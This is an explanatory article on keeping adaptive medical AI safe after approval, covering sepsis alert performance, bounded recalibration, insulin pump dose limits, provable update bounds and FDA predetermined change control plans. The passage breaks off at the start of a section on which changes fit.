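# Guardrails, staged evaluation and clinical follow-up for medical AI that changes after approval

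## What does it mean for a medical AI system to be adaptive?

Medical AI is software that uses a model fitted to data from past patients to help detect disease, estimate risk or choose a treatment. Regulators class much of it as a medical device, so a manufacturer has to present evidence of safety and performance before selling it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for software that supervises model updates, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026.

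An adaptive medical AI system is one whose behaviour can change after release, through retraining, recalibration or adjustment to a patient. A locked model keeps the parameters it had at release, so it always processes the same input in the same way. The difference matters because the evidence for an authorisation comes from testing one version of the software on one group of patients. Developers, hospitals and regulators have three main ways to keep later versions safe: limiting what a model may learn, testing each update in stages, and following up performance and patients afterwards.

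A sepsis alert is a good example of this. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The alert is a program in the hospital's electronic records system that scores every patient at short intervals and notifies staff when a score passes a threshold. The best-known one in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems.

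### Five kinds of change

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was locked, meaning its coefficients did not change, but the hospitals using it changed abruptly in early 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that 9% of patients set off an alert each day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. Part of the rise may have been justified, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. Strictly speaking, the model was not adaptive, because nobody had changed it, but the effect on the ward was much the same as if it had been updated.

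**Periodic retraining by the manufacturer.** Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that each health system fits to its own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found it better than the first version at all four health systems they studied, but in August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations on the new version and more than 100 still on the old one. The manufacturer of Fibresolve, an FDA-authorised program that reads chest scans for a scarring lung disease, also developed a second version. It did so under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which is authorised with the device and lists future changes and how each will be tested. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran,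 Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 also takes in age, sex and a breathing measurement, and that the software falls back on version 1 when those are missing.

A model that uses **continuous learning** trains on new cases as they come in during use, with no separate release. For example, a sepsis alert that adjusted its parameters after every discharge would be a slightly different model on Friday than on Monday, and nobody would have tested the new version. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023) reported that no such system was then approved as a medical device in the European Union. The German notified bodies, which certify devices for the EU market, considered such systems uncertifiable in principle because a certifier needs a defined state to test.

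Some changes fall between this and the manufacturer's releases. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, gives the example of a hospital that starts recording two extra blood markers and retrains its sepsis model on them, within bounds the manufacturer has set. The chapter also distinguishes control over a system's output from control over its learning. A doctor may be free to override a continuously learning alert but have no say over what it learns.

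An adaptive system can adjust to one patient. Some automated insulin pumps use a wearer's recent doses and glucose readings to re-estimate how much insulin that person needs. The same reading can therefore lead to different doses for two people, or for one person at different times. A sepsis alert could similarly learn a patient's usual heart rate. The rule for adjusting can stay fixed, so a manufacturer can test it on many people in advance, but can't test every setting it will produce.

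A medical device's behavior can also change when a third-party model it relies on changes. Suppose the sepsis alert uses a language model hosted by another company to summarize nurses' notes. If that company updates its model, the alert may receive different summaries of the same notes, even though the alert's manufacturer has changed nothing. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on devices built on generative AI through a non-binding discussion paper. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency wants to know how manufacturers should detect such changes.

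Most medical AI on the market in 2026 is at the cautious end of this range. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, with controlled validation for any later modification. Some products, such as insulin pumps, adjust to the individual patient. Continuous learning at the bedside remains largely a proposal. In *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) use "learning medical AI" for software that changes through planned updates, recalibration or drift, and expressly exclude autonomous real-time learning. An adaptive system today is therefore usually a series of locked models, and most of the risk comes from moving from one model to the next.

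### Measuring a sepsis alert

At the rates found in the 2026 validation of the second version of Epic's sepsis alert, about 41 of every 1,000 hospital patients at the University of Michigan develop sepsis. **Sensitivity**, the share of patients with sepsis that the alert catches, was 60% at the threshold the researchers chose, so about 25 of the 41 get an alert and 16 do not. **Specificity**, the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert, was 83%, so roughly 163 of the other 959 get a false alarm. A nurse who responds to an alert will find sepsis about one time in eight.

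Even these figures somewhat overstate the alert's performance. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to about 42%.

A lower threshold raises sensitivity but causes more false alarms. The right threshold also varies by site. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

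**Calibration** is the match between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. A model's raw output doesn't necessarily match observed risk in this way. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from Epic's model did not mean a 60% risk at the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

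Many papers summarise performance in a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can stay high even when the model misses many patients with sepsis. In one test of AEGIS, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted the data used to retrain a sepsis model. AUROC was 0.92 for the original model and 0.91 for the retrained one, while sensitivity fell from 72% to 43%. The retrained model still ranked patients well, but most patients with sepsis scored below the alert threshold.

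**Drift** is a change over time in the patients, the data or the link between data and outcome. For example, a hospital may admit older patients or order a test more often than it used to. It is hard to predict which changes will matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), changes in the number of two blood tests performed shifted the data at one hospital, but two other hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with no detectable shift. Software can spot changes in the inputs as soon as the data arrive. A change in the link between data and outcome (concept drift) is harder to detect because the inputs alone may not reveal it. For example, the same fever and fast breathing may mean something different when a new virus is circulating. The drift score in AEGIS does not cover concept drift.

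Checking the predictions of adaptive medical AI systems requires patient outcomes, which arrive later. **Label delay** is the time between a prediction and when its correctness can be known. This delay is hours or days for sepsis but may be years for a cancer prognosis. Lee and colleagues conclude that such systems need reassessment in stages, starting with early signals and ending with mature outcomes.

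The definition used in the 2026 validation counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so it can help create the label used to judge its accuracy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels. Results also depend on which definition is used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Testing whether an update made the alert worse therefore requires using the same definition before and after the update.

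That comparison is usually a **non-inferiority** test, a test of whether the new version is better than the old one or acceptably close to it. Suppose the current alert catches 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and the hospital will accept a loss of no more than 5 percentage points, called the non-inferiority margin. The test produces an estimated difference and a range of uncertainty around it. If the range runs from 3 points worse to 6 points better, the new version passes. If it runs from 8 points worse to 12 points better, the new version fails, even though the best estimate is an improvement, because a loss of more than 5 points is still plausible.

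How much a pass shows depends on the margin, which is the largest drop in performance the test allows. For Fibresolve, the margin was 10 percentage points. Version 2 passed comfortably, detecting 3.6 points more cases than version 1, with a range from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. But version 1 detected only 41% of cases in that group of patients, so a new version could have missed nearly a quarter of the cases version 1 detected and still counted as "no worse".

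### Why one test before release is not enough

A test before release can show that a particular version worked on particular patients, but retraining replaces that version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could move away from the one the regulator reviewed. Local tuning multiplies the problem, since four health systems that each tuned Epic's model to their own records were in effect running four models, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92.

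Forbidding updates would not keep the original test valid, because the hospital changes anyway. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), a sepsis model built on records from 2008–2010 missed one more patient and raised seven more false alarms per 100 intensive-care admissions when researchers applied it to records from 2017–2019. The model can also cause changes that no test on old records can include. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues point out in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) that a new algorithm may alter clinical practice, and with it the data the algorithm later receives.

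Regulators also can't rely on incident reports to fill the gap, because these reports describe individual events and don't capture a slow loss of accuracy. If a sepsis alert goes from catching 60 patients in 100 to catching 55, each of the five extra misses looks just like the 40 that came before. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices, which concluded for similar reasons that the US reporting system is insufficient for assessing safety and effectiveness.

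### The three controls

A **guardrail** is a preset limit on what a model may learn or how far an update may change it. For a sepsis alert, it might be a fixed list of permitted inputs or a minimum sensitivity for every retrained version. It is meant to catch a model that has learned the wrong thing, for instance from faulty data, or has moved into an untested use. In the sepsis demonstration, AEGIS required at least 65% sensitivity and automatically rejected the version trained on corrupted data. The developers call their thresholds illustrative, and a real product would need its own hazard analysis. A guardrail of this kind cannot protect a locked alert from changes in the hospital, because there is no update to stop.

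**Staged evaluation** means testing an update in successive steps and exposing more patients to it only after it passes the previous step. A hospital might test a new sepsis model on stored records, then on live patients with the scores hidden from staff, then in a few wards, and then throughout the hospital. Running a model on live cases without showing its output to anyone treating the patient is called shadow deployment. Dutta and colleagues did this for over five months, scoring each patient every 15 minutes. The stages are meant to catch an update that performs well on old data but fails on current patients or when busy staff use it. They are not always practical. The four health systems in the 2026 validation could not run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side because they depended on the alerts for care.

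**Clinical follow-up** means collecting outcomes after release, either to check the model's performance or to check the patients it affected. It is meant to catch problems that earlier tests could not, such as later drift or harm that takes months to appear. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical example involving a sepsis alert in intensive care. Clinicians notice fewer alerts for high-risk patients, and monitoring shows worse calibration in some groups. Reviewers then read recent charts to confirm the problem, and the developer recalibrates the model. If that fails, the hospital can restrict the alert or return to an earlier version, though going back can be awkward once staff and record systems have adjusted to the new one. The hospital also needs to identify the patients whom the faulty version failed to flag, because correcting the model does not help them.

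## How can a developer limit what a model may learn?

When a developer retrains a model, a fitting procedure sets the new parameters from the data, and the developer sees the result afterwards. Guardrails limit the possible results in advance. A developer can set limits on several things, from the device's purpose to the largest dose it can give, but a limit on one does not restrict other kinds of change.

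### Where a limit can go

The broadest limit is the **intended use**, which defines the patients, the condition and the decision the device is for. A sepsis alert for adults can't become an alert for newborns just because a retrained version scores well on newborns' records. Regulators hold manufacturers to this limit, but it doesn't restrict how the model changes for adults.

A fixed list of **inputs** keeps a model from using information that predicts the outcome for the wrong reason. A sepsis model retrained on the whole hospital record could rely on antibiotic orders, which predict sepsis well, but mostly because the doctor already suspects an infection. Its alert would then come too late to be useful. The list doesn't help when the meaning of a permitted input changes, such as when a laboratory switches to a more sensitive blood test. Fixing the **architecture** (the model's type and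 size) can also block improvements, and would have ruled out Epic's second, more accurate sepsis model.

Developers can also restrict the **training data**. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, want radiologists to fill in structured templates, because free-text reports vary with the writer and would make the labels inconsistent. They also discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that continues training only on new scans tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones. Mixing some stored cases into each round of training reduces the problem, but privacy law may stop a hospital from keeping them. Rules on data will still admit records that are complete and well formatted but wrong, such as sepsis labels that the alert itself helped to create.

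A developer can also choose which **parameters** may change and freeze the rest. This preserves most of what the model has learned, and the update needs fewer new cases because there are fewer parameters to estimate. However, frozen parameters can't adjust when an old pattern stops holding.

A limit on the **size of each update** keeps one bad batch of data from changing the model drastically. If the developer measures each update from the previous version, many small changes can still add up to a large one. Measuring from the original version limits the total change, but if conditions at the hospital keep changing, the model may eventually reach that limit and stop adapting.

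Limits on the **range of outputs** apply whatever the model has learned. If a pump can't give more than 3 units of insulin as an automatic correction, a wrong estimate that calls for 30 units leads to a dose of 3, but the limit doesn't prevent a wrong dose of 2 units.

The last safeguard is a **return to an earlier version** of the model. González and colleagues call for version control strict enough to reproduce any output from its inputs and the model version that produced it. Reverting shortens the time a bad update can do harm, but somebody has to notice the harm first, and the old version may no longer suit current patients.

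### A worked example: recalibrating a risk score

Recalibration is one of the narrowest updates a developer can make. It leaves the original model alone and adjusts only the risk that comes out of it:

logit(p') = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the original risk, p' is the new one, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Changing a multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, while changing b spreads the risks further apart or draws them together. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces the method to a 1958 proposal by Cox and requires b to be positive, since a negative value would give the patients with the lowest original risks the highest new ones.

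A guardrail could hold b at 1 and let a take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. Statisticians call this restricted form recalibration in the large. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke models, used it for cases where the outcome may have become more or less common.

A patient at 10% risk has odds of 0.111 and a logit of −2.197. At the upper limit, the logit rises to −1.697, which corresponds to odds of 0.183 and a risk of 15.5%. At the lower limit, it falls to −2.697, for a risk of 6.3%. The same guardrail allows different movements for patients who start elsewhere:

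| Original risk | Lowest risk after the update | Highest risk after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 20.6% | 41.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 62.2% |

Suppose the hospital sends an alert at 15%. The patient at 10% would not have triggered one before the update. With a at 0.5, this patient now does, and so does everyone else whose original risk was above about 9.7%. With a at −0.5, a patient needs an original risk of about 22.5%, so everyone between 15% and 22.5% loses their alert. On a ward where many patients score around 10%, an update well within the rules could change the nurses' workload considerably.

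The new alerts may be correct. If sepsis has become more common, patients who used to have a 10% risk may now have a 15% risk, and the hospital should want to know. If faulty data raised the value of a, the same alerts are false alarms. The guardrail limits the size of the error but doesn't show which explanation is right.

*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that recalibration does not change how a model ranks patients by risk, and therefore does not change its ability to separate high risk from low. The AUROC stays the same, so recalibration cannot repair a model that ranks patients badly.

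Holding b at 1 also prevents a correction that some models need. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* tested a model that predicts death within 28 days of septic shock on 962 patients from a second cohort. The intercept was −0.335, which is within the limit of ±0.5, though its uncertainty range extended to −0.600. The slope was 0.830, which suggests that the original risks were too extreme. Applying that slope alone would change a 10% risk to about 14% and a 90% risk to about 86%. The evidence for changing the slope was weaker than for changing the intercept, because the slope's uncertainty range, 0.588 to 1.110, included 1.

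*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* can be used to estimate how much accuracy a model loses when its updates are tightly limited. The study updated a model that predicts whether an early pregnancy is failing, developing in the womb or ectopic. It measured performance with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On more recent patients, the original model scored 0.172. Adjusting the intercepts lowered the score to 0.165, and adjusting the slopes as well lowered it to 0.158. Refitting all the coefficients lowered it only to 0.157, while changing the form of the predictors and adding a hormone measurement lowered it to 0.150. Recalibration alone, meaning adjusting the intercepts and slopes, therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the total improvement, and about four-fifths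 in a similar test on patients from other places.

### Recalibrating after every patient

A limit of ±0.5 is easy to enforce, but someone has to choose the number. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, derived a limit from a performance guarantee instead. Two of the four authors worked at the FDA. Their method puts a recalibration formula around an existing risk model, which can be a "black box", and updates the formula as outcomes arrive:

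1. A patient arrives, and the software predicts a risk using the current formula.
2. The patient's outcome becomes known.
3. The software revises its estimates of a and b using Bayes' theorem and applies them to the next patient.

The estimates begin as a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the original values. The width of this distribution is the guardrail. The narrower it is, the more evidence the software needs before it moves far from the original model. With a wide distribution, a few outcomes can shift the predictions.

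This basic version, BLR, assumes that the best formula stays the same over time. A variant called MarBLR allows it to change, and the developer sets the probability of a change at each step and its likely size. Either version can also include patient variables such as age, or combine the original model with a second one that the developer keeps retraining.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to average loss, where loss is a penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened. If a patient with a predicted risk of 10% develops the disease, the penalty is −ln(0.10), or 2.30. If the patient stays well, it is −ln(0.90), or 0.11.

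Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret. **Type I regret** is how much worse the average loss is than if the original model had never been changed. **Type II regret** is how much worse it is than with the best sequence of formulas in hindsight. Updating too eagerly raises Type I regret, while updating too slowly raises Type II. A locked model has no Type I regret, but its Type II regret can grow very large.

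For BLR, the upper bound on Type I regret is proportional to

(d / T) · log(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of patients. The bound shrinks as patients accumulate and grows with each added parameter. Over 500 patients, the expression comes to 0.022 for the two parameters of simple recalibration and 0.090 for a formula with twelve. The MarBLR bound has an extra term that does not shrink with time, so a developer who allows frequent changes gives up some protection.

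The developer can set a non-inferiority margin and choose a starting distribution that keeps the bound below it. In the simulations, the margin was 5% of the original model's initial loss, or 10% for the twelve-parameter formula. The bound holds however the patient population changes, even if the underlying model is poor.

The software must still be able to return to the original model's predictions, so a formula built around a retrained model has to keep the original score as an input. The outcomes must also be correct and the evaluation unbiased, which is difficult when a prediction affects treatment. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting for missed diagnoses to be discovered, or withholding the prediction from a random subset of patients, but they acknowledge that such approaches have substantial difficulties.

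The guarantee also covers only the average loss over the whole period, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, or for one group of patients throughout. A bound on average loss does not keep sensitivity fixed at a particular threshold, so the alert problem from the worked example remains.

#### What the tests found

In the first set of simulations, the researchers recalibrated a model for two groups of patients, one making up 20% of the population and the other 80%. They measured calibration with an index on which zero is ideal. A single MarBLR formula for everyone lowered the index from 1.371 to 0.590 in the smaller group and from 0.612 to 0.176 in the larger one, but the smaller group's index was still more than three times the larger group's. Adding group membership to the formula narrowed the gap, lowering the smaller group's index to 0.498 but raising the larger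 group's to 0.233.

Another simulation made the original model decay steadily. The model's AUROC started at 0.85 and averaged 0.803 over 500 patients. With BLR and ten patient variables in the formula, the average was 0.819, so updating slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The researchers also deliberately made the retraining worse. They trained a second model on the latest 75 patients and then, after patient 100, on only the latest 30. Performance fell at the switch under every updating method they tried, then recovered as the formulas put less weight on the damaged model. This is roughly consistent with the guarantee, which covers average performance and doesn't prevent worse predictions for patients treated during the dip.

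The test on real records used 108,002 admissions to University of California, San Francisco hospitals between 2012 and 2020. The task was to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

| Version | AUROC | Calibration index (0 is ideal) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, locked | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| BLR recalibration | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| MarBLR recalibration | 0.907 | 0.450 |
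| BLR combining the original and a retrained model | 0.924 | 0.429 |
| Retrained model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison. Ranking was no worse with the guardrail than without it, and calibration was better. But the locked model was easy to beat, because the researchers had trained it on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them with COPD. The study was also retrospective, so no doctor acted on the predictions and they could not influence the outcomes the software learned from.

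### Insulin pumps that adapt to one wearer

Automated insulin pumps already use bounded learning in everyday care. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose, and software tells the pump how much insulin to give. Two FDA-cleared systems, the iLet and the Omnipod 5, limit their learning in different ways.

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, needs only the wearer's body weight to start. According to the FDA's clearance file (2023), it calculates a dose every five minutes using three adaptive controllers. One follows the background (basal) need for insulin, another adds corrections, and the third sets doses for meals. The wearer describes a meal as "usual", "more" or "less" instead of counting carbohydrates.

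Some of the device's dose limits never adapt. The basal rate cannot exceed 11.5 units an hour. An automatic correction is at most 3 units when the sensor is working, or 6 in response to a fingerstick reading when the sensor is offline, and a meal dose is at most 24 units. The software's model of insulin absorption is also fixed. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by diabetes specialists, gives the assumed time to peak as 65 minutes. Wearers can choose among three glucose targets but can't give themselves an extra dose through the device.

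Fixed ceilings suit some wearers better than others. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* reports that the iLet initially assumes a need of 0.6 units per kilogram per day. For a 20 kg child, that is 12 units a day, so the basal ceiling alone would allow almost a full day's insulin in an hour. Other restraints in the algorithm have to protect a child of that size.

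*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports the iLet's pivotal trial. The trial randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 US centres, 219 to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the preceding months. After 13 weeks, HbA1c had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 0.5 percentage points (range 0.3 to 0.6). People on the iLet also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range.

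The trial also tested whether the iLet increased the time participants spent with very low glucose, below 54 mg/dL. The non-inferiority margin was 1 percentage point, which is generous when the typical participant spent about 0.2% of the time that low. The estimated difference was zero, with an upper limit of 0.04 percentage points, well within the margin. The evidence on severe low-glucose episodes, in which someone needed another person's help, is less certain. There were 10 with the iLet and 3 with usual care, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. The difference could easily be chance, but with so few events, the trial can't rule out a real increase.

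A limit that prevents overdosing can leave patients underdosed if they need more than it allows. Two children using the iLet needed additional long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high while the device was already giving the most its algorithms allowed.

The trial tested the learning rule as a whole, since each wearer's device ended up with its own settings. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adaptation, because no group used the same device with learning switched off.

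#### A slower form of learning

Insulet's Omnipod 5 more clearly separates dosing from learning. It adjusts the dose every five minutes but updates its estimate of the wearer's basal need only when the wearer changes the disposable pump, or Pod, about every three days. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes this estimate as a weighted average of past daily insulin use, with the latest four or five Pods counting most. The system can deliver insulin at up to four times the estimated basal rate.

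The software restricts the algorithm further during the first Pod, when the system has no history. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that the estimate usually settles after two or three Pod changes, or six to nine days. Unlike the iLet's fixed basal ceiling, the fourfold limit moves with the learned rate, so it fits people of different sizes. However, the limit also rises if the estimate drifts upwards.

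The evidence for clearance was weaker than for the iLet. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a 13-week trial in which 240 people aged 6 to 70 used the system, with no control group. Average HbA1c fell from 7.67% to 6.99% in children and from 7.16% to 6.78% in adolescents and adults. Participants had three severe low-glucose episodes and one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The FDA concluded that the trial was too small to assess such events and said it would order a study after release.

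The same document warns against using the system with hydroxyurea, a drug that can make the sensor read too high, which would make the pump give too much insulin. A cap on the dose reduces the danger, but the learning rule cannot detect that the reading is false.

#### When the limit or the history no longer fits

A built-in limit can suit most wearers but not those who are pregnant. The lowest glucose target on the Omnipod 5 is 110 mg/dL, while the American Diabetes Association recommends a fasting level below 95 mg/dL during pregnancy. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* suggests that turning off automated mode overnight may help some patients. The FDA's document advises against using the system during pregnancy at all, because nobody had evaluated its safety in pregnant users.

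Learned settings can also become wrong suddenly. If an iLet wearer switches to insulin that is twice as concentrated, the device's record of past doses no longer matches the effect of each dose. The guidance on concentrated insulin therefore calls for a factory reset, which erases the learning, and for entering half the wearer's body weight at restart. Resetting is safer here than waiting for the algorithm to adjust, because the first doses after the switch could otherwise be about twice as strong as intended.

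### Filters on a language model's answers

Developers of language models use "guardrail" differently, to mean a check on what the model tells the user. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for patients' medical questions. A small model first sorts the question by risk and may ask for missing details, such as whether the patient is pregnant. A larger model then writes an answer under instructions tailored to that risk. Two checks score the answer, one for clinical danger and the other for invented or unsupported claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises or blocks it.

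A filter that checks a model's answers does not limit what the model learns. It would work the same way on a model that never changed, and the developer could still retrain the model. But the filter can catch dangerous answers from the first day, including those the original model was already prone to giving, which a limit on updates cannot prevent.

A dose cap on an insulin pump limits outputs, but it also counts here as a limit on learning because it fixes in advance how far treatment can change as the device adapts. The boundary between the two kinds of limit therefore isn't perfectly sharp, and a single product could use both. Mueller (2026), in *SOMA*, proposes a consumer health adviser that learns from its user but can't override fixed rules on safety and on when to seek medical care. The proposal is purely conceptual so far.

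### Small parameter changes with large effects

The main objection to limiting updates is that a small change in a model's parameters can have a large clinical effect. In the recalibration example, anyone can calculate how a shift of 0.5 affects every patient. But a neural network may have millions of interacting parameters, and a tiny shift in some may do nothing while the same shift in others may ruin the model's performance on one type of scan. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that even benign updates can have severe unintended effects, and that common methods for reducing forgetting offer no guarantee against it.

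A developer can let only a simple formula around the model learn. Feng and colleagues can give guarantees for a black-box model because they analyse this formula and not the model. The formula can only reuse scores and variables it already has, so it will not learn to recognise a new pattern in an image. Retraining the underlying model brings back the unpredictable behaviour, although the formula can give a bad version less weight once enough outcomes have arrived.

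A developer can also limit the model's outputs, as the pump manufacturers do. A maximum dose applies no matter how complicated the controller is. This works best when most of the danger depends on a single number. It is harder to apply to a diagnosis, where "cancer" and "no cancer" are both legitimate outputs and the harm comes from giving the wrong one.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose proving in advance that a whole region of parameter values is safe. The developer first states a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on a set of test cases. The method then gives each parameter a permitted range around its current value. It carries those ranges through the network layer by layer to find the worst result that any combination of permitted values could produce, and widens the ranges as far as the requirement allows. A later update can use any data and any training method. If it moves a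 parameter outside its range, the software resets that parameter to the nearest limit.

The researchers tested this method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech and product reviews in several languages, but not on medical data. It generally preserved earlier abilities about as well as standard methods and provided a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The mathematics becomes less useful in deeper and wider networks because the calculated worst case gets more pessimistic. The early layers may then have almost no room to change. In the test on photographs, the researchers retrained only the final layer after the first task.

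The guarantee also needs an allowance for the limited number of test cases. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 3.9 percentage points, so the worst model in the box must reach 93.9% on the test cases to certify 90%. Certifying sensitivity is much harder because only patients with the disease count. At the University of Michigan's rate of 41 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients, the allowance would be about 19 points.

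Even a valid certificate applies only to patients like those in the test set. If the hospital's population changes, the box may preserve good performance on patients the hospital no longer treats. An average requirement also doesn't control how errors are spread across patient groups, unless the developer sets separate requirements for the groups that matter. Two models in the same box could both be 90% accurate but make errors on different patients.

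## Which changes may a manufacturer make without a new review?

Developers choose their own guardrails, but device law determines which updates a regulator must review before release. Legislators wrote most of that law for products that rarely change. The manufacturer decides whether each change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, applies for a new review. A company that wants to retrain a sepsis alert every few months could spend much of the year waiting for reviews.

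Alternatively, the regulator can review the changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like the one for Fibresolve. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that follows it and passes the tests it sets out. The United States has had a law on such plans since 2022. The European Union, Britain and China each handle these changes differently.

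### How the American plans developed

In a discussion paper in April 2019, the FDA proposed that a manufacturer submit two documents with its device. The "pre-specifications" would list the changes the manufacturer expected to make, and the "algorithm change protocol" would explain how the manufacturer would collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the updated model. The paper covered changes to a device's performance, to its inputs and, in limited cases, to its intended use.

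Congress put a narrower version of the idea into law in December 2022. A change that follows an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) needs no new submission, as long as the device stays within its intended use. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency issued draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final text on 4 December 2024. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that complies with the law.

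The FDA's final guidance differed little from the draft. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the agency widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, added an example of a device packaged with a drug, and clarified what happens when an update fails a test.

The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025. The guidance's web page lists no changes from the December text and describes the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) also describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the earlier version. So the reissue seems to have kept the basic approach, though the wording may differ in places.

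### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles a sepsis alert. An intensive care monitor reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more unstable patients.

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. For the monitor, the manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms significantly. Sensitivity must stay within a set non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the model, whether software or people will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test.

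The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

1. **Data management** covers where new cases come from, how experts label them, and how the manufacturer keeps test cases out of the training data.
2. **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers an update, such as a certain number of new cases or evidence of drift.
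3. **Performance evaluation** sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version.
4. **Update procedures** cover how users will learn about the change, how the manufacturer will monitor the new version, and whether it can return to an earlier one.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the original device with a version containing each change alone, then considers the changes' combined effect and how they affect one another. For example, retraining a monitor and letting it accept a new blood pressure sensor might each work well alone, but together they could cause too many alarms.

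The FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with every change in it. If problems remain, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA can then authorise the device alone, but later significant changes will need their own submissions.

### Which changes fit

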